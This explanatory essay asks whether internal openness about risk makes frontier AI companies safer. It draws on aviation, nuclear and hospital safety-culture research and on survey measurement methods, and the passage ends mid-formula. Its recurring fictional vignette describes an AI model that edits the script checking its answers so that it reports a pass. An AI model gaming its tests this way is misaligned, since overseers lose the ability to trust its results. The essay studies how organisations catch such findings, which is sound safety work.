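# Does internal openness about risk make AI organisations safer? Evidence from AI companies and other high-risk industries

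## What a culture of openness about risk is and how it might prevent harm

A transparency culture is a set of shared habits inside an organisation: people who notice a risk say so, the information reaches someone who can act on it, and the organisation responds and learns. Most of what researchers know about such habits comes from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and heavy industry, where the wider idea is usually called safety culture. Writers on AI have applied this idea to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that the people who see a danger first often sit several levels below those who make decisions.

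### From a log file to a decision

Ruth, a fictional engineer at a frontier AI company, is testing a new model on programming tasks nine days before its release. The model passes a task that every earlier model failed. Curious, she opens the log and finds that instead of solving the task, the model edited the script that checks the answers so that it would report a pass.

Ruth writes to her team lead. He suspects the test setup, which has been unreliable all month, and asks her to run the task again. This time the model solves it honestly. The team lead writes "one checker issue, not reproduced" in his weekly summary. His manager condenses eleven such summaries into a slide that marks the programming tests green. The executive in charge of the release looks at the slide, asks a sensible question about something else, and approves the release. The company has lost Ruth's finding even though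 nobody lied or silenced her.

For her discovery to prevent any harm, five things had to happen. Someone had to notice the behaviour, report it, and get the report to a decision-maker with its meaning intact. The decision-maker then had to act, perhaps by delaying the release and rerunning the tests with the checker locked. Finally, the company had to learn from the incident, so that every other team locked its checkers too. Because every step is necessary, the chance that the whole sequence works is the product of the chances at each step.

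People can miss a risk because they don't look for it, as when an engineer checks only a model's score, or because they look in the wrong place. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers worried about racial bias, yet they used past spending to measure medical need. Black patients spent less for the same illness, so the model underestimated how sick they were. Openness among staff could not have helped until somebody noticed the problem.

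Researchers use the term *voice* for telling someone who could act about a problem, and *silence* for knowingly withholding it. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) lists what keeps people quiet: the extra work, doubt that management will do anything, perhaps a wish to forget the episode, and above all fear of getting themselves or a colleague into trouble. Many people in Ruth's position would have stayed quiet, because her message made her own lead's test setup look bad nine days before a deadline.

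Information about risk can be lost between a team and senior management even when no one acts in bad faith. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that managers at each level have an incentive to pass on good news. Senior management may then receive only a small fraction of the information it needs and systematically underestimate the risk.

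Even a well-informed executive may do nothing. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) gives the example of Barings Bank, whose London managers noticed, just before the bank collapsed, that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the accounts of its Singapore office. "But there was always something else more pressing," the group treasurer said afterwards. Finally, an organisation fails to learn when a fix stays within one team. If Ruth's lead locks his own checker and tells nobody, another team will run into the same trick later.

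Complex systems always contain undiscovered weaknesses, and Reason accepts that this is true even where the safety culture is excellent. He says that good and bad cultures differ in what an organisation does about the weaknesses it already knows of. This is a narrower and more plausible claim than "openness makes things safe".

### Openness, safety and blame

Ruth's case concerns only internal transparency, which is openness among an organisation's own staff and board. External transparency means disclosure to regulators, customers or the public. A company could have external transparency without internal transparency, for example by publishing a long and sincere safety report compiled from the green slide. The terms are easy to confuse because Campos and colleagues use "transparency" only for external communication and discuss speaking up under "culture".

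Safety culture is a broader term that covers the shared values and practices that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's daily decisions. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail safety body, states that no universal definition exists and offers several, including "the way we do things around here". A company can be open about risk without having much of a safety culture. Its staff might discuss Ruth's log frankly with everyone up to the executives, who might still release the model because a competitor is about to release one.

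Safety climate is employees' shared perception, at a given time, of how much safety matters where they work, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Culture changes more slowly. *Human Factors and Organizational Issues in Health Informatics*, a 2025 review, describes it as relatively stable and shared by an organisation's members. A survey taken the week after layoffs might show a sharp drop in safety climate even though the underlying habits had hardly changed.

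Psychological safety is the shared belief in a team that speaking up, asking a question or admitting an error will not bring punishment. It mainly affects whether people say what they have noticed. In its guidance, the Irish health service (HSE) says that staff should feel psychologically safe, but should also take part in decisions and have the skills, support and time to improve things. Ruth felt safe enough to write to her lead, but her trouble began after that.

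In a just culture, staff can report honest errors without punishment, but reckless acts still bring sanctions. Reason rejects a general amnesty because the workforce would find it neither credible nor fair. He borrows a test for drawing the line, which is whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same in that position. If so, blaming the individual achieves nothing. The engineer who left the checker script open to editing would very likely pass this test. One who switched off the logs to meet a deadline, knowing the rule against it, might not. Reason estimates that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

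### Chernobyl and the phrase "safety culture"

Reason dates the idea of a safety culture to 1980, but the phrase became common only after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. That August, Soviet engineers presented their account of the accident in Vienna. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wrote up the meeting in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). The group relied on the Soviet view that the operators' rule-breaking was the main cause. It concluded that plants must supplement formal procedures with a "nuclear safety culture", but did not define the term.

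Five years later, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) gave the standard definition. It defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance". Reason found this wording too pious to be much use, because it describes an ideal but not how to reach it.

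The advisory group's second review of the accident, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), matters more for the question of openness. By then the group had learned much more about a fault in the control rods, which operators dropped into the core to shut the reactor down. At Chernobyl, a length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When a fully withdrawn rod started to fall, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel and briefly strengthened the reaction there, so an emergency shutdown could at first increase the reactor's power.

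This fault had come to light at the Ignalina plant in 1983, and an accident at a Leningrad reactor of the same type had pointed to related weaknesses in 1975. Some people in the Soviet industry had noticed the problems, and some had evidently spoken about them, but those who knew failed to act and nobody corrected the rods. The knowledge also did not reach the control room at Chernobyl, where the operators did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why.

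External secrecy is part of the explanation. Reason writes that Soviet authorities wanted citizens to believe nuclear power was perfectly safe, so they released nothing about accidents, even to people inside the industry who needed to know. He quotes the Soviet nuclear engineer Medvedev as saying that people at nuclear power stations had not told each other about accidents for 35 years. Internal and external transparency differ, but a policy of hiding bad news from the public can end up hiding it from staff too.

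### Reason's informed culture and Westrum's three types

Reason argues that an organisation needs an informed culture, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of what could make it fail. Serious accidents are too rare to supply that knowledge, so the organisation has to collect reports of small errors and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Only staff can provide these reports, so the organisation needs a reporting culture. It also needs a just culture, because staff will hold back if they expect punishment. A learning culture is the willingness and competence to draw the right conclusions and carry out reforms. Reason thinks this is the easiest culture to design but the hardest to make work, because it requires action.

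He adds a flexible culture, in which, when events speed up, authority passes to whoever knows most and afterwards returns to the normal hierarchy. The idea comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which run a hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than its hazards would suggest. On a US Navy aircraft carrier with about 70 of its 90 aircraft in the air, researchers watched senior non-commissioned officers advise commanders and direct lieutenants. Ruth's company would be flexible if she could hold the release for a day on her own authority.

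Reason argues that culture matters more than one extra technical safeguard because it affects every layer of defence. Hazardous technologies have many such layers, and a disaster requires a gap in all of them at once. Unrelated gaps seldom line up, but a bad culture can open gaps in every layer and leave them open. The argument is good, though his figures support it less than he suggests. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident was 42 times as high on the most dangerous airlines as on the safest. Reason attributes most of this difference to culture because airlines everywhere fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. However, he does not measure culture at those airlines, and they also differed in money and national setting.

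The American sociologist Ron Westrum started instead from leaders. In his 1988 typology, staff watch what their leaders care about and handle information to match. In pathological organisations, leaders care about personal power, and staff hoard information or use it as a weapon. In bureaucratic organisations, leaders care about rules and departmental territory, so information moves through the standard channels, often too slowly. In generative organisations, leaders care about the mission, and information gets to whoever needs it. According to DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide for software teams, pathological organisations punish messengers and bureaucratic ones neglect them.

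Ruth works in a bureaucratic organisation. In a pathological one, her lead might have told her to delete the log, and in a generative one, the executive would probably have heard about it from Ruth. *The “Transparency for Safety” Triangle* recounts how later writers expanded the scheme to five levels, with reactive, calculative and proactive organisations between pathological and generative ones. Westrum's types describe how well information moves, and good information flow serves whatever goals an organisation has. A generative company that puts speed first may therefore be faster without being safer.

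### A channel is not a culture

A company can have every part of a safety culture that Reason describes and still lose Ruth's finding. Reason imagines a manager who ticks off a reporting system, a fair disciplinary procedure and some expensive safety improvements. Reason asks this manager how many levels separate the person who collates safety information from the chief executive, and whether a safety post is a good career move or a post for people whose careers are over. The IAEA advisory group that defined safety culture in 1991 likewise expected organisations to read its description and answer that they did all this already, and it warned that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. Soviet regulations contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, as the IAEA's 1992 report notes, but nobody enforced them.

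The same caution applies to a safety framework, which is a frontier AI company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Ruth's company might have a good framework and an anonymous hotline. She would still have had no reason to call the hotline, because as far as she could tell, her lead had dealt with the matter.

People have long disagreed about whether managers can deliberately build a culture. Some see culture as something an organisation has, a set of practices that managers can change, while others see it as something an organisation is, which grows out of the beliefs of everyone in it. Reason favours the first view for most of his chapter, because practices are easier to change than adults' values and people who act in a certain way tend to end up thinking that way, but he partly accepts the second view by the end. He also warns that anyone convinced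 that their own organisation has a good safety culture is almost certainly mistaken, which should concern people who rely on companies' descriptions of themselves.

### The idea in writing on AI

Campos and colleagues, at the organisation SaferAI, make culture one of six parts of risk governance for AI developers. They want staff to feel able to raise concerns, partly because someone at an AI company may discover a new danger by chance, much as Ruth did. Their version of a just culture rules out retaliation for speaking up, but it omits the sanctions for recklessness that Reason thought essential to a just culture's credibility.

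Kroll and colleagues argue from past disasters, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, that people knew of the hazards beforehand and did not act on them. They find the same preconditions across the technology industry: a "no bad news" culture, permanent rush and weak internal controls. Their remedies include senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who are critical by temperament. Both papers reason by analogy from other industries. The analogy seems strongest for the way less bad news reaches each higher level of a hierarchy, which has little to do with the technology. It is weaker for noticing hazards, since a nuclear engineer usually has a better idea of what a dangerous reading looks like than Ruth has of what a dangerous log looks like.

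### What would count as success

If openness works, it should lead to fewer harmful events, faster detection or better decisions. With faster detection, Ruth would find the trick in an afternoon, rather than a customer finding it six months after release. Better decisions are the hardest to observe, because a well-informed executive may still release the model, and nothing bad may happen whether or not it is released.

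The number of reports depends on how many events occur and on the reporting rate, which is the share of events that someone reports, so a rise in reports is not success in itself. Suppose a company has 100 near misses one year and staff report 10 of them, and the next year it has 50 and staff report 40. Reports have quadrupled while near misses have halved. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, since it could happen because work has become safer or because staff are afraid to report.

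Reason reports that the rate at which British Airways flight crews filed safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. This is what we would expect if reporting reduced risk, but the airline graded the risks itself and Reason gives no comparison with other airlines. He also cites a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which workers made more suggestions under a new reporting scheme, but accidents did not fall significantly. After workers learned to recognise critical incidents in a follow-up, injuries were 56 per cent less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before.

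## What theory predicts: when openness helps and when it backfires

Staff can speak up more, as they did in the Swedish study, without making accidents much rarer, because speaking up is only one step in dealing with a hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that someone at Ruth's company notices 80 per cent of hazards. Whoever notices speaks up 60 per cent of the time, 70 per cent of those reports reach a decision-maker with their meaning intact, and the decision-maker acts on half of them. The company then deals with 16.8 per cent of its hazards (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168).

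| | Noticed | Voiced | Reaches a decision-maker | Acted on | Hazards dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 16.8% |
| More people speak up | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 25.2% |
| Everyone speaks up | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 28.0% |
| Managers act more often | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 30.2% |
| More people speak up and managers act more often | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 45.4% |

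Even if every employee who noticed a hazard spoke up, the company would deal with only 28 per cent of hazards. It would deal with slightly more if employees spoke up as often as they do now and it acted on nine reports in ten. Learning, the last of the five steps, helps the company handle future hazards. If the company passes on the lesson from half of the hazards it deals with, only 8.4 per cent of hazards lead to a fix that protects other teams.

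Each number is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them is valid. But the calculation also assumes that a company can improve one step without affecting the others, which may not be true. If the extra reports overwhelm managers, who then act on a third of them instead of half, the company is back at 16.8 per cent.

The calculation also assumes a single witness. If three engineers could each notice the hazard and speak up, independently and with the same chances as before, at least one of them would do so 86 per cent of the time, and the company would deal with 30.1 per cent of hazards. But colleagues often miss the same hazards. If all three engineers look only at the model's score, for example, the share of hazards dealt with drops to 26.2 per cent. If they also share a boss whom none of them wants to annoy, so that they all speak or all stay quiet,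 the company deals with no more hazards than it would with one witness.

### Why people stay silent when nobody threatens them

Ruth's decision to speak can be put as a rough sum. Let V be how much she cares about preventing the harm, and c what speaking costs her in time, awkwardness and worry. Let a be the chance that managers will act, and r the chance that a colleague will report the problem anyway, in which case her own report adds nothing. She speaks if

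a × (1 − r) × V > c

Suppose V is 100 and c is 10. If managers act half the time and nobody else will speak, the left side is 50 and she speaks. It falls to 5 if managers act only one time in twenty, or if they act half the time but she is 90 per cent sure that someone else will report the problem. In both cases she keeps quiet, even though nobody has threatened her.

Fear raises c, even when nobody has made a threat. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that are hostile to anyone who raises a problem without a solution. They also mention that Meta's chief operating officer named her conference room "Only Good News". Employees could infer from the name that they should leave out bad news.

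The belief that reporting is pointless lowers *a*. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. Kroll and colleagues treat this as a case of suppressed bad news, but an analyst at the bank might simply have concluded that there was no point in reporting such a result.

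The belief that someone else will speak raises r. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls a similar effect social shirking, and gives it as one reason why hiring more guards may make a nuclear site less secure. He also warns of common-mode errors, in which one cause defeats all the guards at once, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of these three effects. Adding witnesses could similarly make a report less likely. If the presence of two colleagues cuts each person's chance of speaking from 60 to 20 per cent, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of the three speaks is about 49 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a single witness.

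Because a appears in the sum, managers who act on reports also encourage people to make them. The steps in the table are therefore linked, and acting on past reports may encourage openness more than promising that nobody will suffer for making new ones.

### When being watched makes people conform

If silence is the problem, one remedy is to let managers see more of what their staff do. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that more information about an employee never hurts the employer when the difficulty is getting the employee to work hard and pay can depend on what the employer observes. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, found an exception for experts who care about their reputations. He distinguishes between seeing the results of an expert's decision and seeing the decision itself.

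Prat's abstract worked example can be restated as a safety decision. An engineer must judge whether a model is sound or flawed. She is either able or weak, and neither she nor her boss knows which. Both the model's two possible states and the engineer's are equally likely. An able engineer always recognises a sound model, but her impression of a flawed one is right only half the time. A weak engineer's impression is right half the time for either kind of model. The engineer's only goal is for her boss to think she is able.

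Suppose the model seems flawed to her. That impression is right two times out of three, so the boss would benefit if she acted on it. But it is also slightly embarrassing, because weak engineers have it more often than able ones. If the boss knew she had it, he would lower his estimate of the chance that she is able from 1/2 to 1/3.

If the boss learns only whether an employee's judgement proved right, the employee has no reason to hide her impression. She can look able only by being right, so she follows her impression and is right 5/8 of the time.

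Now let the boss see the judgement as well. If he expects her to be honest, this is how likely he will think it that she is able:

| Her judgement | The model proves sound | The model proves flawed |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Flawed" | 0 | 1/2 |

Saying "sound" makes the engineer look at least as good as saying "flawed", and sometimes much better, whatever the truth turns out to be. So she says "sound" regardless of what she thinks. The boss understands this and learns nothing from her answer, which is now right only half the time. He loses useful warnings and his means of telling able engineers from weak ones.

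This result depends on how able engineers differ from weak ones. If able engineers also caught at least three-quarters of flawed models, a warning would no longer make an engineer look weak, so she would stay honest and the boss would gain by watching her. If able engineers instead stood out by spotting flaws that others miss, everyone would raise the alarm to look able. Prat's argument therefore predicts that engineers will conform to whatever clever people are supposed to think, whether that is that the model is fine or that it is dangerous.

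Prat also shows that conformity gets harder to prevent as results get harder to see, because only the fear of failure deters it. If nobody will ever learn whether the model was flawed, the engineer can say "sound" at no risk. This seems to be the part of Prat's theory that matters most for AI safety, where a bad judgement about a rare danger may not come to light for years, if ever. Prat's remedy is to delay disclosure. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, releases the working papers behind a decision only after the government has carried it out.

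Prat's model assumes that the expert has no conscience, cannot explain her reasoning and doesn't know how good she is. In an earlier version, experts knew something about their own ability, which weakened conformity but did not remove it. The model also fits release decisions only loosely, because a boss usually knows whether a release went ahead, while Prat has in mind investors who see a fund's yearly return but not its trades. His evidence is suggestive at best. American pension funds, whose investors question managers about strategy, seem to have done worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. Field tests of being observed, covered later, are a better check.

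Even so, Prat's distinction is useful to a company that wants openness. Ruth's executives need to know that a model edited its own checker, but they don't need to read every half-formed guess in her team's chat. If they read the chat, the team might stop writing its guesses down.

### Can openness prevent accidents in complex systems?

Prat's engineer has an impression that her boss lacks, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some accidents nobody knows the danger beforehand. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the debate, quotes him: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

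Perrow thinks serious accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily follow. The other is tight coupling, which means that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. However open an organisation is, people can't report a danger that nobody has seen, and a report is little use if the accident is over in minutes. Adding safeguards may not help either, because they make the system more complex.

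Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues replied with studies of hazardous work that went well, on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control. They found technical expertise, a high priority on safety, close attention to problems and a habit of learning. Sagan, who sides mostly with Perrow, sums up their view fairly: "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned the findings into five principles. An organisation should attend to weak signals of failure, resist simple explanations, stay close to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to expertise. Ruth's company broke at least two of these when her lead dismissed the edited script as a "checker issue" and nobody above him asked the person who had read the log.

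High-reliability theorists can point to aircraft carriers, where planes land at night in bad weather, mostly without accident. This is hard to explain if organisation makes no difference. Perrow's categories also fit the accident record poorly. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) observes that he put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet commercial aircraft have very few accidents and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He rated manufacturing and mining as much less prone to such accidents, but refineries, chemical plants and mines have often been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how complex some systems were from how often they failed.

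Leveson and colleagues are equally critical of high-reliability research. Its researchers picked organisations because they had good safety records, then credited those records to the practices they found. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether organisations with bad records had the same practices. The chosen organisations were also unusually easy to run safely. La Porte wrote that their staff knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing", and their technology changed slowly. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, so they could stop flying in bad weather.

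A frontier AI company has none of these advantages. Its technology changes every few months, its engineers can't fully explain what their models do, and it earns nothing from a model it holds back. The carriers are therefore weak evidence that the practices would work at an AI company, though these differences don't show that they would fail.

The well-known aircraft carrier practice of letting even the lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing may transfer better. Leveson and colleagues point out that it works because sailors can only decide to abort, which is almost always safe. At a busy airport, however, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from a crossing runway. Letting Ruth hold a release for a day would usually be safe, as on the carrier, but the delay could be dangerous if the release fixed a flaw in a model that customers were already using.

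Leveson and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen when every part works as specified, which limits what speaking up can do. The Mars Polar Lander crashed this way in 1999. Its landing legs produced a brief spurious signal when they unfolded, as engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as it was designed to, and shut off the engines in mid-descent. Neither the leg engineers nor the programmers had a fault to report. They needed to tell each other routinely about ordinary things, such as what their signals looked like and what their code assumed. Openness about risk has to include these exchanges, which a reporting system built for raising alarms would not produce.

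Scott Sagan's *Limits of Safety* tests the two theories on American nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory because the weapons had a seemingly excellent safety record and avoiding an accidental war was a top priority for national leaders. In formerly classified archives, Sagan found a series of close calls that few people had known about. He drew a political conclusion from them, writing in a short conference summary, also called *Limits of safety*, that the members of these organisations have parochial interests, which limit what they learn from accidents and near-accidents. *Origens dos acidentes*, a set of Brazilian lecture slides on the book, lists the ways this happens: people deny responsibility, report less than they know and rewrite the history of the event.

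Sagan argues that whole units, as well as fearful individuals, may play down near misses. A squadron or a product team that reports one gives its rivals and budget-holders something to use against it, so its members may agree to describe the event as proof that their safeguards worked. The archives contained written records of the close calls, yet the organisations had learned less from them than they could have. But Leveson and colleagues note that readers can take Sagan's near misses as evidence either of luck or of defences that held every time. High-reliability theorists can reasonably say that an organisation with many close calls and no catastrophe must be doing something right.

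Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, describes the dispute's core arguments as remarkably stable and reports complaints that neither camp defines its terms precisely. Writers on AI have started to take sides. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, identify mechanisms common to the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters and find similar ones in AI development. They warn that an organisation can comply fully with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe. That is surely possible, but they chose their cases for their bad outcomes, just as the high-reliability researchers chose theirs for their good ones.

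The most sensible approach is that of Leveson and colleagues, who assess particular systems rather than whole industries. A release decision is loosely coupled because it can wait a day while someone reads a log. Thousands of AI agents acting on live computer systems are much more tightly coupled, and a report that takes a week to pass up the hierarchy will arrive too late. Openness should therefore do more good for release decisions than for live agents, where the company also needs automatic limits.

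### Can a company install a culture?

Kroll and colleagues warn that an executive who accepts all this can't create a safety culture just by ordering one. They take up the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. In their view, a culture makes certain actions legitimate but doesn't carry them out. It may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the decision will stand only if the airline has already decided to accept the consequences.

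Being allowed to raise a concern therefore doesn't ensure that it affects the decision. Kroll and colleagues think this depends on whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time. They are sceptical of official critics for the same reason. In experiments, an assigned devil's advocate has little effect when the dissent isn't genuine or the others regard it as a procedure. Documents can also become "expensive but meaningless rituals".

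They say that exercises and simulations work only inside a safety culture, but no result could disprove this unless someone measures the culture separately and in advance. Without that measurement, any success can be taken to show that the culture was right, and any failure that it was missing.

Their best example also suggests that a well-chosen device can have a large effect. Large technology companies use an error budget, which sets how much downtime a service may have. When a team has used up its budget, it delays new features until the service is stable again. Executives can override the rule, but the process is deliberately difficult and leads to a written review. An error budget is close to something a company can simply install. Kroll and colleagues reply that it works because leaders commit themselves in advance, which may be the most practical idea in their paper. But an outage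 is obvious within minutes and costs the company money. Harm from a model may appear slowly and fall on somebody else, so leaders have less reason to keep a similar commitment.

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk policy, gives reasons why AI companies in particular will struggle to build a safety culture. Such a culture usually rests on agreement about the dangers, and people in AI don't agree. Workers in other industries stay careful because they meet the hazard often or could be hurt by it, whereas most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or threaten other people. Airlines and nuclear plants maintain safe habits with checklists and drills for known dangers, but many AI risks are hard to address that way. He adds that the field took its norms from universities, where few researchers worry about harm from their work, and from start-ups that prize speed.

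The disagreement he describes is real. Kroll and colleagues, for example, want AI companies to learn from Chernobyl but dismiss worries about future systems escaping control as a distraction. Still, people who disagree about catastrophic risk can agree that a specific incident in a log file is a problem. If a model edits the program that checks its work, that matters both to someone worried about catastrophe and to someone who only wants the software to work.

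The lack of feedback is a more serious obstacle, but companies can partly overcome it. Engineers can run a model thousands of times in a day and watch it fail without causing harm, which reactor operators can't do with a reactor. Manheim himself recommends looking for risks in advance through audits and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It is unclear whether small failures in testing resemble the large ones that matter. Manheim may also overrate other industries' attention to safety. Boeing works in one of the most safety-conscious industries, yet Kroll and colleagues report that business pressure led it to suppress many safety activities on the 737 MAX.

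### Predictions to check

These arguments lead to different expectations, and some of them conflict.

- If the five-step arithmetic is roughly right, a programme that only encourages people to speak will increase reports much more than it reduces harm. Harm should fall when managers also start acting on what they hear.
- If futility explains much of the silence, reporting should rise after managers visibly fix something, even if the rules on punishment stay the same. It should fade where people never hear back.
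- High-reliability theorists should expect organisations with better safety cultures to have fewer later accidents than others facing the same hazards. There is a hint of this in Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, where a better safety-culture score went with less serious harm across 25 children's healthcare organisations, although the overall high-reliability score did not.
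- On Perrow's view, investigators of the worst accidents should often find that nobody could have given a warning. Every inquiry that turns up an ignored memo counts against him, at least for that accident.
- Sagan's argument implies that the gap between what happened and what people reported will be widest where the truth would embarrass the unit that files the report. Automatic logs could reveal this.
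- If Prat is right, people will dissent less when their superiors can watch them deliberate, above all where results are slow to appear.
- Kroll and colleagues would expect two companies with identical hotlines and policies to treat the same warning differently. A company that had promised in advance to stop for certain findings should stop more often than one that decides each time.

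## How openness and safety culture are measured inside organisations

To test these predictions, most researchers measure an organisation's openness with staff questionnaires. Others interview and observe staff, or trace individual warnings through the organisation's records. Each method covers only part of the process from noticing a hazard to learning from it. For instance, a questionnaire can show whether staff feel safe raising a problem, but not how many hazards they miss.

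### Four questionnaires

The usual measure of psychological safety comes from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999). Edmondson observed and interviewed teams at a manufacturing company, then turned some of what she heard into survey statements. Team members rate seven statements from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). One is "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Another, "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", is scored in reverse, so a 7 counts as a 1. The rest concern raising tough problems, rejecting people for being different, asking for help, undermining colleagues and valuing each other's skills.

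The statements don't mention products or hazards, so an AI company could use them unchanged. But they cover little beyond people's willingness to speak. Ruth would probably have rated her team highly, even though the company lost her finding.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) released its hospital survey in 2004. People have since used it in about a hundred countries, according to *Psychometric properties and criterion related validity of the Norwegian version*. *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture* describes how Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues developed the second version for the agency. This version has 32 items in ten groups, including openness, learning, response to error and management support. A hospital's score on each item is the percentage of staff who give a favourable answer.

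In a trial of this version at 25 hospitals, 83 per cent of respondents said that staff in their unit speak up about things that might harm patient care, but 71 per cent said that staff do so when someone with more authority is doing something unsafe. Sixty-eight per cent said that staff hear about changes made because of reports, and only 53 per cent disagreed that staff feel their mistakes are held against them.

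*The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) describes a staff survey used in hospitals and clinics that was adapted from one for airline crews. Its 60 items fit on one double-sided page, and one version includes "In this ICU, it is difficult to discuss mistakes". Forty of the items originally formed six scales: teamwork, safety climate, job satisfaction, management, working conditions and stress recognition, which is people's awareness that stress affects their work. Across 203 clinical areas in three countries, one respondent in five found it hard to speak up about a problem with patient care, though the share was zero in some areas and half in others.

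Researchers from the Nordic countries designed the NOSACQ-50 safety climate questionnaire for workplaces of any kind. Respondents use a four-point scale to rate 50 statements, such as "We who work here break safety rules in order to complete work on time". NFA, the Danish research centre for the working environment, reports more than 140,000 respondents in its international database (NFA, 2026). In NFA's guide, *Interpreting the Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire NOSACQ-50 results*, an average above 3.30 is good and one below 2.70 indicates a great need for improvement.

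Managers and supervisors in the database give higher scores than workers on all seven of the questionnaire's themes. They average 3.23 on how justly management handles safety, while workers average 3.03. A company can therefore raise its overall score just by surveying more managers. NFA also warns that the database over-represents companies that wanted to be measured, many of which already manage safety actively. Hospitals also choose whether to send their results to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*. An organisation that scores "average" against either database may therefore be better than average for its industry.

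### From individual answers to a team's score

Researchers first check whether people answer related statements consistently. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If a scale has k statements and the answers to any two of them correlate, on average, by r, then (in its standardised form)

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlations among Edmondson's seven statements average about 0.40, which gives the alpha of 0.82 that she reports. Researchers commonly want at least 0.70. But alpha also rises with the length of a questionnaire, and fourteen statements with the same average correlation would give 0.90. Consistent answers can also be untrue, as when someone protects herself by ticking the most favourable box every time.

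A team score also makes sense only if teammates see things similarly and teams differ from one another. The intraclass correlation, or ICC(1), is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between teams:

ICC(1) = variance between teams / (variance between teams + variance within teams)

*The role of collective affective commitment*, a study of hospital nurses, gives 0.05 to 0.20 as the typical range for the intraclass correlation, which measures how much people's answers depend on their team. Edmondson found 0.39 for psychological safety, so team membership had an unusually large effect on answers. She found only 0.04 for job involvement, which depends more on individual temperament.

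A second version of the statistic, ICC(2), measures how reliable a team's average is when n people answer:

ICC(2) = n × ICC(1) / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC(1))

With an ICC(1) of 0.15, the average of ten team members' responses has a reliability of 0.64. With three members, the reliability is 0.35, which is too low for ranking teams.

Scores can also be reliable when organisations differ only slightly, if enough people in each one respond. In the American hospital trial, the reliability of hospital scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 across the ten groups of items. But each hospital had 174 respondents on average, and at that number a reliability of 0.80 requires only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers to lie between hospitals. The survey can detect differences between hospitals, but where somebody works is a very weak predictor of how she will answer.

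Scores for smaller units are usually more informative. *Application of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) in primary care* (Olesen, Juhl and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study of five Norwegian nursing homes in which differences between homes explained less than 1 per cent of the variation on every scale. Differences between wards explained at least 10 per cent on safety climate, working conditions and perceptions of management. They explained none on stress recognition, which suggests that this scale measures individuals and not a shared culture. Sexton and colleagues likewise found that attitudes generally vary more between the fleets and departments of one airline than between airlines. If AI companies are similar, a single score for a whole company will hide most of the important differences within it.

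The agreement index r_wg tests whether the members of one team agree:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance expected from random answers)

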